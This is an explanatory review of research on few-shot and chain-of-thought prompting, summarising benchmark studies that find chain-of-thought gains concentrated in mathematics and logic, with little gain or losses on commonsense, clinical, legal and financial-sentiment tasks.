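# Do the gains from few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting hold across tasks and domains?

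## What are few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, and what is a gain measured against?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well what is likely to come next in a passage. A user gives the trained model some text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. With the same parameters, the model may answer a question correctly or incorrectly depending on what else the prompt contains. A prompt strategy is a deliberate change to the prompt meant to improve the answers.

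Few-shot prompting puts solved examples, or "shots", before the question; a prompt without any is zero-shot. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before its final answer. Both came into wide use after reports of large gains between 2020 and 2022. How far those gains carry over to other work depends on the tasks the researchers tested and on the baseline, the result they compared each strategy with.

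### How researchers test a prompt

Researchers test whether a prompting strategy helps by using a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of many questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the model's responses. Accuracy is the percentage of questions the model gets right. A program creates the prompts by inserting each question into a template, which supplies the fixed wording and layout.

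The model replies in free text, so a rule or program, called the answer extraction, has to find the final answer before anyone can score it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) queried the model twice for every question. The first prompt drew out the reasoning. The second repeated that reasoning and added an opening for the answer, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The program then kept the first number that followed, so from "probably 375 and 376" it would keep 375.

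*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes prompting in three steps. A prompt I(q) presents the question q, the model samples a reply y from the probability distribution p(y | I(q)), and the recorded answer is a = extract(y). A prompting strategy changes I but not the model. The score also depends on extract, because a poor extraction rule can cause a correct reply to be marked wrong.

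Six benchmarks come up again and again in work on these strategies:

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 school word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic; Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions in seven subjects and five grades of difficulty, and *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced it with exact-match scoring. MATH-500 is a smaller selection.
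- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), contains 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with five per subject reserved as examples for few-shot prompts.
- BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 language, logic and counting tasks on which, as *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains, the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. Some of them have shortcuts: *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) points out that in the task on geometric shapes, three line commands always mean a triangle.
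- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily settle them.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest of 15 problems with whole-number answers. It is also one of the contests from which MATH took its problems, according to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022).

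### One question, four prompts

Sprague and colleagues illustrate their experiments with a GSM8K question about the size of a crowd. Courtney reports 48 people, Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%, and the model has to work out how many people there were if Kelly is right. The table gives the question, slightly reworded, in four forms.

| Prompt | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
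| Direct prompt (zero-shot) | Courtney counted 48 people at a concert. Kelly says that this was 20% too high. If Kelly is right, how many people were there? Give only the final answer. |
| Few-shot | A shop raised a price by 10%, to 55 dollars. What was the old price? The answer is 50. *Then the concert question.* |
| Zero-shot CoT | *The concert question, then:* Let's think step by step. |
| Few-shot CoT | A shop raised a price by 10%, to 55 dollars. What was the old price? The old price times 1.1 is 55, and 55 / 1.1 = 50. The answer is 50. *Then the concert question.* |

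Courtney's error is 20% of the true number, x, so x + 0.2x = 48. That gives 1.2x = 48, and x = 48 / 1.2 = 40. Taking 20% off 48 gives 38.4, which is wrong because the 20% applies to the true number, not to 48.

A language model produces its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. With the direct prompt, the first token or two commit the reply to 40 or to 38. With either CoT prompt, the model can first write down 1.2x = 48 and then divide with that equation already in the text. This doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) includes a solution to this same question that proceeds in orderly steps but ends at 38.4, because the first step takes the percentage of the wrong number.

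The shop example in the table matches the concert question unusually closely because both require undoing a percentage increase. Researchers normally use the same few examples for a whole benchmark, so most questions have only something general in common with their examples, such as being word problems.

### The gain and its baseline

The gain from a strategy is a subtraction:

gain = accuracy with the strategy − accuracy under a stated baseline

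A gain is measured in percentage points, and its size depends on the baseline. Kojima and colleagues ran all four kinds of prompt on GSM8K with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. Accuracy was 10.4% with the zero-shot prompt, 15.6% with eight examples that gave bare answers, 40.7% with "Let's think step by step", and 48.7% with eight examples that included worked reasoning (few-shot CoT). Few-shot CoT therefore gained 38.3 points over the zero-shot prompt, 33.1 over the same number of examples without reasoning, and 8.0 over the one-sentence instruction. The 8.0-point gain is the relevant one for deciding whether writing examples is worth the trouble.

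"The model without chain of thought" can mean several things. Under a default baseline, the model gets only the question, with no added strategy and its settings unchanged. Under a requested baseline, the prompt asks for only the final answer, but the model can still write more. Under a forced baseline, the evaluator writes the opening of the answer for the model and cuts the reply off after a few words.

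The difference matters because of spontaneous reasoning, in which a model writes out its working even though the prompt didn't ask for it or asked it not to. A baseline that contains such working already includes part of what CoT is supposed to add. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured the gains of 29 models against both a requested and a forced baseline. In about one pair of models in five, switching baselines reversed which model gained more.

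Prompted CoT also differs from a reasoning mode. A user can add the words "think step by step" to any model's input, whereas a reasoning mode is a built-in setting of a model whose developer trained it to reason at length before it replies. Some models let the user switch this mode on and off, but Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and do not let users turn reasoning off. Adding a CoT instruction to such a model tests reasoning with the instruction against reasoning without it, whereas the 2022 experiments used models that had no reasoning mode.

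### How the expectation of general gains arose

Few-shot prompting became prominent with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI presented in 2020. At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the parameters unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them. They compared this with giving one example and with giving only an instruction, on more than two dozen datasets that covered translation, question answering, reading comprehension, commonsense questions and arithmetic. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy was 64.3% with only the instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last figure was the highest any model had achieved without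 looking things up, including fine-tuned models.

Brown and colleagues ran the same tests on seven smaller models, down to 125 million parameters, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened as models grew. They interpreted this cautiously, as "perhaps suggesting" that larger models learn better from the prompt, and warned against treating their chart of 42 pooled benchmarks as a rigorous measure. Even at full size, few-shot GPT-3 struggled on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on the reading-comprehension sets RACE and QuAC. They also called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because an instruction may leave the form of the answer unclear. Examples may therefore help partly by showing the model what format to use.

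Multi-step problems remained a weak spot. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen signs of what was missing: when they fine-tuned a model of 6 billion parameters to give GSM8K answers with no intermediate steps, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, brought the steps into the prompt. They wrote eight examples with the reasoning spelled out and compared them with the same examples carrying only answers. Their baseline was therefore ordinary few-shot prompting. They tested five families of models on five sets of mathematical word problems, five commonsense tasks and two symbolic puzzles, such as joining the last letters of the words in a name. Some of their GSM8K results, in percent:

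| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

The result in the last row made the method famous. With eight examples in its prompt, PaLM, a Google model, beat the 55% scored by a GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second model to pick its best solution. Wei and colleagues concluded that CoT helps only at around 100 billion parameters and hurts most models below 10 billion, which tended to write fluent but illogical steps. Some of their own results don't fit this pattern neatly. PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion parameters,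 while the much larger LaMDA gained fewer than 8. On a task that asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 55.1% to 75.2%.

They also tested whether the reasoning itself produced the gain. With LaMDA on GSM8K, accuracy fell to 6.4% when they replaced the steps with a row of dots and to 6.1% when they moved the steps after the answer, both about the same as with no reasoning. The gain in this test therefore depended on the steps having content and coming before the answer.

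The gains were uneven across tasks from the start. With CoT, the largest PaLM went from 7.6% to nearly 100% on the last-letter puzzle. On word problems that need a single operation, it scored 94.1% with or without CoT. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it gained 1.8 points, while the largest GPT-3 lost 6.0 points. Wei and colleagues therefore expected CoT to help most when a task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and greater size alone has brought little improvement. They also wrote that the method could apply, at least in principle, to any task that people can solve through language.

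Kojima and colleagues then removed the examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Their baseline was the question followed by an answer cue such as "The answer is". They used the same sentence on twelve datasets of arithmetic, commonsense, symbolic and other logical reasoning, and called it task-agnostic because, unlike examples, it doesn't have to be rewritten for each task. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. Of the 16 sentences they tried on MultiArith, this one did best, and "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%. They tested 17 models with 0.3 to 540 billion parameters, and again the benefit grew with size in the GPT-3 and PaLM families and was absent in the small models.

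Commonsense questions were again the exception. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need a few linked facts, the result depended on the answer cue. With one cue, the instruction raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. With the plainer cue "The answer is", it lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 52.3%. Blind guessing should get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the 12.7% baseline most likely means that many replies contained no answer the extraction could read. Kojima and colleagues did not count StrategyQA as a gain.

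Despite such exceptions, by 2024 Sprague and colleagues believed that many readers of this literature expected a CoT prompt to beat a direct one on nearly all reasoning problems. To check, they reviewed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the gains concentrated in mathematics and logic.

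## On which tasks does chain-of-thought help, and why?

The broadest evidence comes from Sprague and colleagues (released in 2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024, none of which had a reasoning mode, so their findings describe what a CoT prompt did for models of that generation.

They sort tasks by how symbolic the problems are. A problem is symbolic if it fits naturally into an agreed formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. In their notation, a function f turns the question q into a symbolic expression S = f(q), and a solver then computes the answer, solve(S). For example, "12 × 4" is symbolic, but a CommonsenseQA question about where on a river one can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not. Someone could model the river question with predicate logic or a physics simulation, but there is no agreed way to do so.

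Many tasks require both logic and common sense. MuSR, a set of long stories with questions about them, includes murder mysteries in which the murderer is whoever had motive, means and opportunity. Applying that rule is simple logic, but deciding whether a character had a motive takes ordinary reading and common sense.

### Published comparisons

Sprague and colleagues started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought (CoT) at least twice, then searched these for experiments that compared a CoT prompt with a direct prompt on the same model and dataset. This left 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without regard to the results. If a paper tried several CoT prompts or several direct prompts, they used the best of each. They excluded methods that query the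 model several times, models fine-tuned for CoT, and systems that use external tools.

CoT helped most on three categories of task, raising accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across these three, average accuracy was 56.9% with CoT and 45.5% without. Across all other tasks, it was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without. The authors do not treat this 0.7-point difference as an advantage for CoT, because CoT uses more computation, which could instead be spent on asking the direct question in several ways and combining the answers.

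They also examined the ten largest gains outside the three categories. Several came from tasks that involve symbolic work. The largest was on BIG-Bench Hard, which consists largely of algorithmic, arithmetic and logical problems. Its navigation task, for example, amounts to counting steps. The moral scenarios in MMLU pose two separate questions, so the model has to combine two answers. Other gains are harder to explain this way, including those on ScienceQA, a set of school questions from the natural and social sciences, and on a task that asks models to state how confident they are.

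Explaining exceptions after seeing the results makes any rule look better than it is. But papers tend to report methods that worked, which should inflate gains in every category, so the near-zero average outside mathematics and logic is stronger evidence that chain-of-thought helps little there.

### Tests on 14 models

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 20 datasets. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered every question once with a zero-shot CoT prompt and once with a direct prompt that told it to answer immediately. A model could in principle have reasoned despite that instruction, so the researchers measured where the answer began in each reply. It almost always began within the first 60 characters with the direct prompt, and usually several hundred characters in with CoT. They also adjusted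 the answer extraction until it failed on no more than about 15% of replies for any model and dataset.

The table gives their accuracies in percent, averaged over the 14 models.

| Category | Some of the datasets | Direct | CoT | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH, GPQA | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard; FOLIO and ContextHub (logic) | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
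| Knowledge | MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro; ARC (school science) | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR; questions from the US law-school admission test | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

Chain-of-thought raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 18.5% to 85.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's on MATH from 22.8% to 64.4%. The paper highlights these gains of 66.9 and 41.6 points, but its full results include slightly larger gains of 67.2 points for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K and 45.3 for GPT-4o Mini on MATH. Writing out the steps doesn't help a model that can't carry them out. Llama 2 7B gained only 0.2 points on MATH, where it solved about 4% of the problems with either prompt.

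The mathematical average understates the effect because it includes GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%, and every model scored between 18% and 29% with either prompt. A dataset on which all the models score near chance can't show whether a strategy helps. The average gain on the other three mathematical datasets is about 37 points.

On commonsense tasks the two prompts performed almost equally well, and on CommonsenseQA nine of the 14 models did slightly worse with CoT. More surprisingly, CoT brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together, such as "What is the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin?" So CoT doesn't always help when a question needs several steps. The steps in these questions require facts rather than calculations.

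Most of these datasets call for a letter, a number or a short phrase. To see whether longer answers behave differently, the authors used BiGGen Bench, a collection of open-ended requests. In the CoT condition, the model planned its response before writing it. Another model, GPT-4o Mini, then graded the response, but not the plan, from 1 to 5. Averaged over the 14 models, the share of responses scoring at least 4 was 72.3% with planning and 71.5% without. Results for individual models varied widely, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 12.1 points and Qwen 2 7B losing 23.7. The authors suggest that planning in advance may not be enough to bring out a model's reasoning. The average difference may also be small because a long direct response already gives the model room to work things out, unlike a single-letter answer.

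The pattern didn't depend much on the prompt. Four common CoT wordings performed about equally well on average across seven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B. Almost the same datasets benefited when few-shot CoT was compared with few-shot prompts whose examples gave only answers. The exception was a MuSR task on assigning people to teams, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 66.8% with the zero-shot direct prompt and 65.2% with zero-shot CoT. With one solved example in the prompt, it scored 63.6% when the example gave only the answer and 89.2% when it showed the reasoning.

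### Which of the small gains are real?

A gain of one or two points can arise by chance, because a dataset is a sample of the questions one could ask. Sprague and colleagues therefore used a paired bootstrap to test the gains on the 13 datasets in the knowledge, soft-reasoning and commonsense categories. This method repeatedly draws questions from the dataset at random, with replacement, to form a new set of the same size, and recomputes the gain on each new set. If the gain stays positive in nearly every set, the particular choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

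Testing 14 models on 13 datasets gives 182 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about nine of them would look significant even if CoT had no effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 182 ≈ 0.00027. On a small dataset, only a large gain can meet this threshold, so a result that fails the test may still reflect a real but modest effect.

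Fifty-nine of the 182 comparisons (32%) passed. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, where the gain came mainly from mathematical questions. Another 10 were on StrategyQA and 6 on MuSR.

The last two are the main exceptions to the rule that CoT helps only with mathematics and logic, and both have features that favour CoT. StrategyQA consists of questions designed to be solved in steps. CoT's gain on it averaged about 4 points over the 14 models but was absent in the strongest ones. Mistral 7B gained 10.3 points, while GPT-4o lost 1.0. MuSR's stories have an underlying logical rule, and its gains didn't fade in the same way. GPT-4o rose from 70.8% to 87.6% on the murder mysteries and from 45.3% to 67.6% on questions about where a character would look for an object.

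### The equals sign in MMLU

MMLU spans so many subjects that an average gain on it gives little indication of which questions benefit. To identify them, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each question and in the model's CoT reply. They found that whether the question or reply contained an equals sign was as predictive as all the other features together.

Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's MMLU score by 4.2 points, with 2.4 coming from questions with an equals sign and 1.8 from the rest. Only 10.3% of the questions had an equals sign, so the gain on those questions was 2.4 / 0.103, or about 23 points. On the other 89.7% it was 1.8 / 0.897, or about 2 points. The difference was larger on MMLU Pro, which contains more calculation. GPT-4o gained about 39 points there on the 44% of questions with an equals sign and about 1 point on the rest.

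The paper's summary, that as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU comes from questions with an equals sign, describes an extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B, which gained only 1.9 points in total. Across the 14 models, the share on MMLU ranged from 10% to 100%, with a median of about 62%. The median on MMLU Pro was about 89%. Most models therefore gained a point or two on MMLU from questions without an equals sign, and the authors found no feature that predicted where this gain would appear.

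An equals sign predicted where chain-of-thought would help better than broad subject labels did. With chain-of-thought, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the business questions in MMLU Pro rose from 44.0% to 67.8%, and the study found that such questions often involve sums of money.

Users can't use this test to decide in advance whether to ask for CoT, because an equals sign in the reply appears only after the model has written out its reasoning. The sign also partly reflects the model's method rather than what the problem required.

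### Separating planning from execution

Solving a word problem takes two kinds of work. Planning means extracting the quantities and working out how they relate. Execution means carrying out the calculation. For the concert question in the previous section, the plan is that the true number equals 48 / 1.2, and execution is the division that gives 40. Sprague and colleagues separated the two stages to find out which one CoT improves. They had the model write its plan in a formal language, a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical formulas for logic, and then varied who carried it out. All the prompts were few-shot, and there were five conditions:

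- Direct answer: the model gives only the answer.
- CoT: the model reasons in ordinary language, then answers.
- Plan, then direct answer: the model writes the formal plan, then states the result with no further working.
- Plan, then CoT: the model writes the formal plan, then works through it step by step.
- Plan, then external solver: the model writes the formal plan, and a Python interpreter or an automatic theorem prover called Z3 computes the result.

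They ran four models on five datasets. GSM8K-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers substituted. FOLIO and ContextHub are logic problems; in the deductive part of ContextHub the model reasons from premises to a conclusion, and in the abductive part it works backwards. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

| Condition | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, deductive | ContextHub, abductive | FOLIO |
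|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 58.9 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| CoT | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then CoT | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| Plan, then external solver | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 73.9 | 70.0 |

Comparing a direct answer with a plan followed by a direct answer isolates the effect of the plan, which added 3 to 4 points on every dataset for this model. The comparison also shows that adding text before the answer does not always help much, since a written program helped very little.

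Comparing accuracy with and without written working, given the same kind of plan, measures how much it helps to execute the plan step by step. On GSM8K, adding the working raised one model's accuracy from 42.2% to 94.7%. The other three models gained between 34 and 59 points.

Plain CoT and a formal plan followed by CoT scored within about 3 points of each other on all five datasets, so writing the plan as a program added little to plain CoT.

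Comparing CoT with an external solver shows how well the model executes a solution itself. The solver did not help the larger models on GSM8K, where they already scored above 90% with CoT. On GSM8K-Hard, the solver scored 68.0% compared with 47.8% for CoT, and on the deductive logic problems it scored 91.7% compared with 67.5%. The authors conclude that CoT is a poor but universal approximation to a symbolic solver, and recommend using a solver where one exists.

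That recommendation holds only if the model can express the problem in the solver's language. Across all four models and five datasets, the solver beat CoT in 12 of 20 cases. It lost to CoT on FOLIO with every model, mainly because the models often wrote formulas that Z3 could not run. This happened 17% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B and 47% for Mistral 7B, and those failures were replaced with random guesses.

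### What theory adds

All these models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can build only on what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many operations, each depending on the one before, the model can perform before it produces the next token. If that token is the answer, the model may have too few layers for a long calculation. Writing an intermediate result loosens this limit because the result becomes part of the input for the next pass.

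*Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) cites a 2023 proof by Guhao Feng and colleagues that transformers of limited depth benefit from CoT on arithmetic. The proof uses circuit complexity, the study of how large and how deep a network of simple operations must be to compute something. Sprague and colleagues cite other theoretical results implying that written steps fundamentally extend what a transformer can compute.

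Results of this kind show what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, but they don't establish that a trained model uses its written steps in that way. They also give no reason to expect a gain when the hard part of a question is knowing a fact, since extra passes can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### Does the execution account follow from the data?

For arithmetic, the evidence is strong. With a plan in place, written execution more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K and tripled it on GSM8K-Hard. CoT accuracy also fell by half between the two datasets, from 96.1% to 47.8%, although their problems differ only in the numbers. Larger numbers make execution harder but shouldn't affect planning. Execution can't explain the whole drop, though, because accuracy also fell from 94.4% to 68.0% when a Python solver did the calculations, and Python multiplies large numbers as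 easily as small ones. The new numbers may have led the models to write worse programs, or may have made some questions or reference answers unreasonable. The models may also have seen GSM8K problems in training, which is why the study included GSM8K-Hard.

The experiment is weaker evidence that planning contributes little, because unreliable execution hides some of the benefit of a better plan. Suppose a model finds the right plan for 70% of questions without writing it down and for 90% when it writes it down, and can silently execute a plan correctly 45% of the time. Writing the plan then raises accuracy from 31.5% to 40.5%, a gain of 9 points. With perfect execution, the gain would be 20 points. The small gains from writing a plan and then answering directly are therefore compatible with CoT improving both planning and execution. The data do show that, on arithmetic, planning isn't much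 use without written or external execution.

The account fits logic problems less well. On the deductive part of ContextHub, GPT-4o Mini scored 44.3% with a direct answer, 56.2% with a plan and a direct answer, and 59.2% with CoT, so the plan alone produced most of CoT's gain. Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.0%, 55.8% and 73.0% in the same three conditions. Its direct-answer score is suspiciously low, since guessing among the three possible answers should get about a third of the questions right, so part of its gain probably comes from undoing a bias in the direct answers. On FOLIO, Llama 3.1 70B scored within 4.4 points of its direct-answer result in every condition.

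The paper extends this account to other tasks by arguing that commonsense questions gain little because they have nothing to execute. This is plausible and agrees with the MuSiQue result, but the paper doesn't test it, since its experiment covered only mathematics and logic. The gains on MuSR suggest that a little structure can be enough for a task to benefit. Tracking where each character last saw an object is also a kind of execution, even though the facts come from a story.

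### Law, medicine and finance

If the pattern holds, CoT should help with professional tasks that require calculation and do little for those that consist of reading and judging text. Studies from 2025 allow a partial check, though few of them compare reasoning with no reasoning under otherwise identical conditions.

Law is the field where one might most expect an exception, because lawyers reason in steps that no formal system fully captures. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, November 2025) introduced MSLR, a dataset built from 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading. Legal experts and a language model together annotated an average of 43 reasoning steps per case. The study tested 19 models on the cases with three prompts. The standard prompt asked for a legal analysis with a complete chain of reasoning. One CoT prompt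 added a sequence of reasoning steps designed by experts, from the formation of the inside information to the penalty. The other told the model to devise its own sequence and follow it.

They scored each reply by the share of the experts' steps it contained and by another model's grade for logical coherence. The expert route raised the share of matched steps for 13 of the 19 models, but by an average of only 0.8 points. GPT-4o's share rose from 66.1% to 71.8%, and its coherence score rose from 68.5 to 89.0. Models trained to reason at length mostly got worse. QwQ-32B's coherence score, for example, fell from 93.7 to 59.9, and lawyers who read such replies found misapplied provisions and invented content. The self-devised route did better than the expert one.

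The study is less relevant to CoT than its title suggests, because the standard prompt already asks for a chain of reasoning. MSLR therefore measures the effect of prescribing a route to models that are already reasoning, and can't show whether reasoning beats a direct answer in law. The expert route also names the stages that the step score measures, so a higher score may mean only that the model covered the right headings. The grader, DeepSeek-R1, was one of the 19 models tested and gave its own replies the highest coherence score under the standard prompt, although it agreed with human experts on 88% of a sample of 380 grades.

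A much larger study in medicine includes a proper direct condition. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks include classifying text, extracting diagnoses or events, and answering questions. The direct prompt asked for only the final answer, and the CoT prompt added an instruction to work step by step. The study scored each task by its own measure and averaged the scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

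CoT lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3, and weaker models generally lost more. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.2. Wu and colleagues also reran four of the models with four versions of each pair of prompts and found losses of similar size. Reading a clinical note involves little computation, so the pattern Sprague and colleagues found would predict no gain, but not a loss this consistent.

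To look for causes, Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 check the reasoning of four models on three difficult tasks, one predicting death in hospital and two making diagnoses. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's replies and in 23% to 28% of the other models' replies. A clinician who reviewed a sample noticed models treating a condition from the patient's history as a current one. Such errors show how written reasoning could mislead a model, but not how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the loss may also come from the format of the replies, because an answer that the scoring program can't read gets no credit, however good the reasoning. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues had to exclude models that gave a valid answer less than 90% of the time under CoT.

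They also found that wrong CoT replies contained more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations than right ones. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that CoT helps with numbers, because the comparison is between right and wrong replies to the same prompt, and questions full of measurements may be harder with any prompt.

In finance, the best-documented task is sentiment classification, which involves no calculation. Vamvourellis and Mehta of BlackRock tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini on 4,845 sentences from financial news, each labelled positive, negative or neutral by five to eight people with financial knowledge. They compared four prompts: label only, short reasoning then label, long reasoning then label, and label then explanation. They measured performance with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and weights the three labels equally;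 a perfect score is 1.

GPT-4o with no reasoning did best. On sentences where all the annotators agreed, it scored 0.895 without reasoning, 0.841 with short reasoning and 0.866 with long reasoning. GPT-4.1's score fell more with short reasoning, from 0.890 to 0.776. The gap was smaller on sentences where the annotators disagreed.

GPT-4.1 still dropped from 0.890 to 0.830 when the prompt asked for the label first, even though an explanation written after the label can't change it. More than half of the model's loss with short reasoning may therefore come from the wording of the prompt, and the rest from the reasoning itself.

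Some of the "errors" are also debatable. The annotators usually labelled a 1% rise in sales as positive, whereas a model that reasoned at length might call it neutral because the rise is too small to matter much, a conclusion Vamvourellis and Mehta describe as economically sound. The score measures agreement with quick human judgements, and deliberate reasoning can differ from these without being wrong. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (Zheng, Zhao and Li, 2025) found that CoT made little difference to sentiment analysis more generally and that the models relied mainly on the examples in the prompt.

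The execution account predicts that chain-of-thought prompting will help with financial calculations. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) sorts practice questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams into conceptual questions and those that need computation, which make up about a fifth of the total. With no examples, GPT-4o answered 79.5% of the conceptual questions correctly but only 44.7% of the calculations. Giving the models relevant reference text raised their accuracy on conceptual questions by 2 to 3 points but hardly changed it on calculations. The main obstacle in the calculations is therefore setting them up and carrying them out, rather than missing knowledge.

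A test of that prediction would change only the request for reasoning, and studies differ in how close they come to this. For multiple-choice questions from the last of the three CFA exams, *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) uses a CoT prompt that also casts the model as a qualified analyst and tells it to restate the question and assess every option. The direct prompt does none of this, so any of these additions could contribute to a difference in accuracy. The medical prompts in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) come closer because both present the same question and options, and the CoT version adds little more than the instruction to think step by step.

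## When does chain-of-thought make answers worse?

Sprague and colleagues found an average gain near zero outside mathematics and logic, but written reasoning can still make answers noticeably worse on individual tasks, such as the clinical tasks that Wu and colleagues tested. Several groups have looked for other such tasks, and they propose different causes for the harm.

### Tasks on which deliberation also harms people

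People do some things worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used psychological research on this effect to predict where CoT would fail. They expected CoT to hurt performance on tasks where verbal thinking makes people worse and the human limitation responsible also applies to language models. They chose six tasks that met the first condition and judged that three of them also met the second.

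The largest losses came from artificial-grammar learning. A finite-state grammar is a set of states with lettered arrows between them, and every path from the first state to the last spells a word. One grammar might let a word start with T, continue with any number of S's and end with X, so TSX and TSSSX belong to it but TSPX does not. People who study words from such a grammar can often recognise new ones without being able to state its rules, and in some experiments telling them to look for the rules made them worse at it. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each one, the prompt contained 15 words from the grammar, and the model judged whether a new word belonged. Half of the 44 new words belonged, and the other half differed from a word in the grammar by one letter, so guessing scores 50%.

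In the face-recognition task, the model received a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five other pictures. People who describe a face in words tend to recognise it less well afterwards. Liu and colleagues made the test hard to solve with words by making all the faces in a problem match one description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair.

In the third task, the model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique colour, and earlier feedback stayed in the prompt, so the model could get every label right by matching colours to that feedback.

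For the remaining tasks, Liu and colleagues thought that models differ from people in the way that matters:

- Judging whether two statements contradict each other. People get worse at this if they first explain how both could be true, but most models did little better than chance without reasoning, so they had little to lose.
- Estimating how much water makes two cups spill at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words, but models have no experience of movement to draw on.
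- Choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features. People saw each statement for about a second and had to rely on memory, whereas a model can reread the whole list.

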